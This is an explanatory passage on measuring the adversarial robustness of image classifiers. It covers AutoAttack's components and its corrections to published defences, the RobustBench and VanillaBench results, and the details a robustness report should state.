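Croce and Hein compared losses and step sizes on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. With PGD's best fixed step size, changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average accuracy from 54.8% to 50.5%. Replacing the fixed step size with APGD, which removes the need to tune it for each network, lowered accuracy further, to 48.5%. Changing the loss therefore had a larger effect than changing the step size.

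The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) searches for the nearest misclassified input by approximating the classifier's decision boundaries as flat, much as DeepFool does. The non-targeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes. The targeted version avoids this by considering only the boundary between the true class and one target class.

APGD with the DLR loss was targeted because targeted searches were more effective on CIFAR-10, where they usually lowered measured accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points more than non-targeted searches, and by 12.5 points more on one network. Non-targeted searches did better on most MNIST networks, as in the tests by Gowal and colleagues, but Square Attack was stronger than either on that dataset. The cross-entropy version stayed non-targeted because researchers already used it widely and it worked best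 against randomised defences.

### How much accuracy AutoAttack removed

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recently published defences. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was larger than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and larger than 30 points for 8. For roughly half, it was less than 4 points. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the result the defence's developers obtained with 180 restarts of PGD.

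The table shows five CIFAR-10 networks, attacked with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The first is from Mądry and colleagues and the second is from Wong and colleagues. The other three are defences by Wang and Zhang (2019), Xiao and colleagues (2020), and Pang and colleagues (2020).

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
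| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Wong | 83.3% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 43.7% | 53.3% | 43.2% | 46.1% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.8% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

On the first two networks, the three white-box attacks give nearly the same results and the black-box attack does worse, as expected. On Wang and Zhang's network, the cross-entropy attack used alone would have seemed to confirm the reported 66.9%, but the targeted attacks cut that figure by more than half. On Xiao's network, FAB-T found no errors, and the black-box attack beat all three white-box attacks, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

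The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable. A network's accuracy under it was never more than 12 points above its accuracy under the best single attack, while for the cross-entropy attack the gap reached 89 points. No attack was always the best. Different attacks sometimes fooled a network on different images, which is why the accuracy of Wang and Zhang's network under all the attacks combined is lower than under any single one.

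AutoAttack also needed changes for defences that add randomness. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and switched to non-targeted losses. They left out FAB because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can make the network classify them correctly again. They ran nine tests on six such networks, and in seven, accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure.

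*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switched losses partway through a PGD run and found errors that a fixed loss misses. Combining cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered average robust accuracy by 1.05 percentage points, and combining it with DLR lowered it by 1.39. The paper concludes that no single loss is reliable enough. These drops are small next to the 30-point corrections of 2020, but large enough to change the ranking of two similar defences.

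### RobustBench in 2026

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. It generally excludes classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation loop to classify an image, because such defences often hinder gradient attacks without making the network much more robust.

Developers can adapt a defence to a fixed test, deliberately or not, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the leaderboard lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, which is the lowest under any accepted attack. The best known accuracy is the better figure to quote.

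*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the leaderboard's results for 186 networks. The table gives average accuracies, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. The last column compares each network's clean accuracy with that of an ordinarily trained network of the same or similar design.

| Test | Networks | Clean | Robust | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
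| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network under the L∞ budget has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, compared with 44.0% robust accuracy for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained. The newer network still fails on about a quarter of the images, although people barely notice changes within this budget. The newest CIFAR-10 networks in the collection date from 2024, so they may not reflect the best methods of 2026.

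Bunzel argues that papers should report the loss of clean accuracy, because a company choosing a classifier needs to know how much accuracy it would give up for robustness. The exact loss is uncertain. For 94 of the 184 networks with a comparison, no published accuracy existed for an ordinary network of the same design, so Bunzel used a similar one. For example, Bunzel compared the large WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which probably makes the loss look too small. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points instead of 17.5, while on the two CIFAR-10 tests it was slightly larger than in the table.

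### What a report of results should state

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to describe every attack they ran, with its settings, and to prefer a few different, well-tuned attacks to many similar ones. BIM and PGD, for example, differ only in their starting point, so running both adds little. Reports of successful attacks can also omit settings. Engstrom and colleagues give the number of steps but not the step size or the number of restarts, although they published their code.

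How a report combines attacks can change the result as much as the attacks themselves. If A is the set of attacks, including all restarts and targets, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\min_{a\in A}\,\big[f(a(x_k))=y_k\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two attacks fool a classifier on opposite halves of the images. Accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but this formula gives 0%, because an attacker who can try both would succeed on every image.

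The number of images also matters. Croce and Hein used whole test sets except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. For a measured accuracy of 27.6%, a sample that size gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points, so differences of one or two points between ImageNet networks may be due to chance.

Papers can also use "robustness" for something other than surviving the worst image an attack finds. Zhang and colleagues measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier stays correct when someone changes the image at random:

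$$\Pr_{x'\sim p}\Big[\max_{i\neq y} z_i(x')-z_y(x')<0\Big]$$

Here p is the distribution of the random changes. This measure is reasonable for accidental noise, but it can be close to 100% for a classifier with no resistance to attack. The two-layer MNIST network of 2013 made no errors under moderate random noise, although smaller adversarial changes fooled it on every image.

A complete report therefore needs at least the following details. The last column fills them in for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

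| Item | What to state | AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any error or a chosen class | Any error |
| Choice of targets | Which classes, how many, and how the attacker picks them | All nine wrong classes, in two of the four attacks |
| Budget | Norm, size and pixel scale | L∞, 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Steps | Number, step size, and whether more steps change the result | 100 per gradient-based run, with automatic step sizes in APGD; 5,000 queries for Square Attack |
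| Restarts | Number, and how the report combines them | One run per loss or target |
| Loss | The loss for each attack | Cross-entropy, targeted DLR and margin; FAB-T minimises distance |
| Success criterion | Which outcomes count, and on which images | A wrong label from any of the four attacks; accuracy covers the whole test set |
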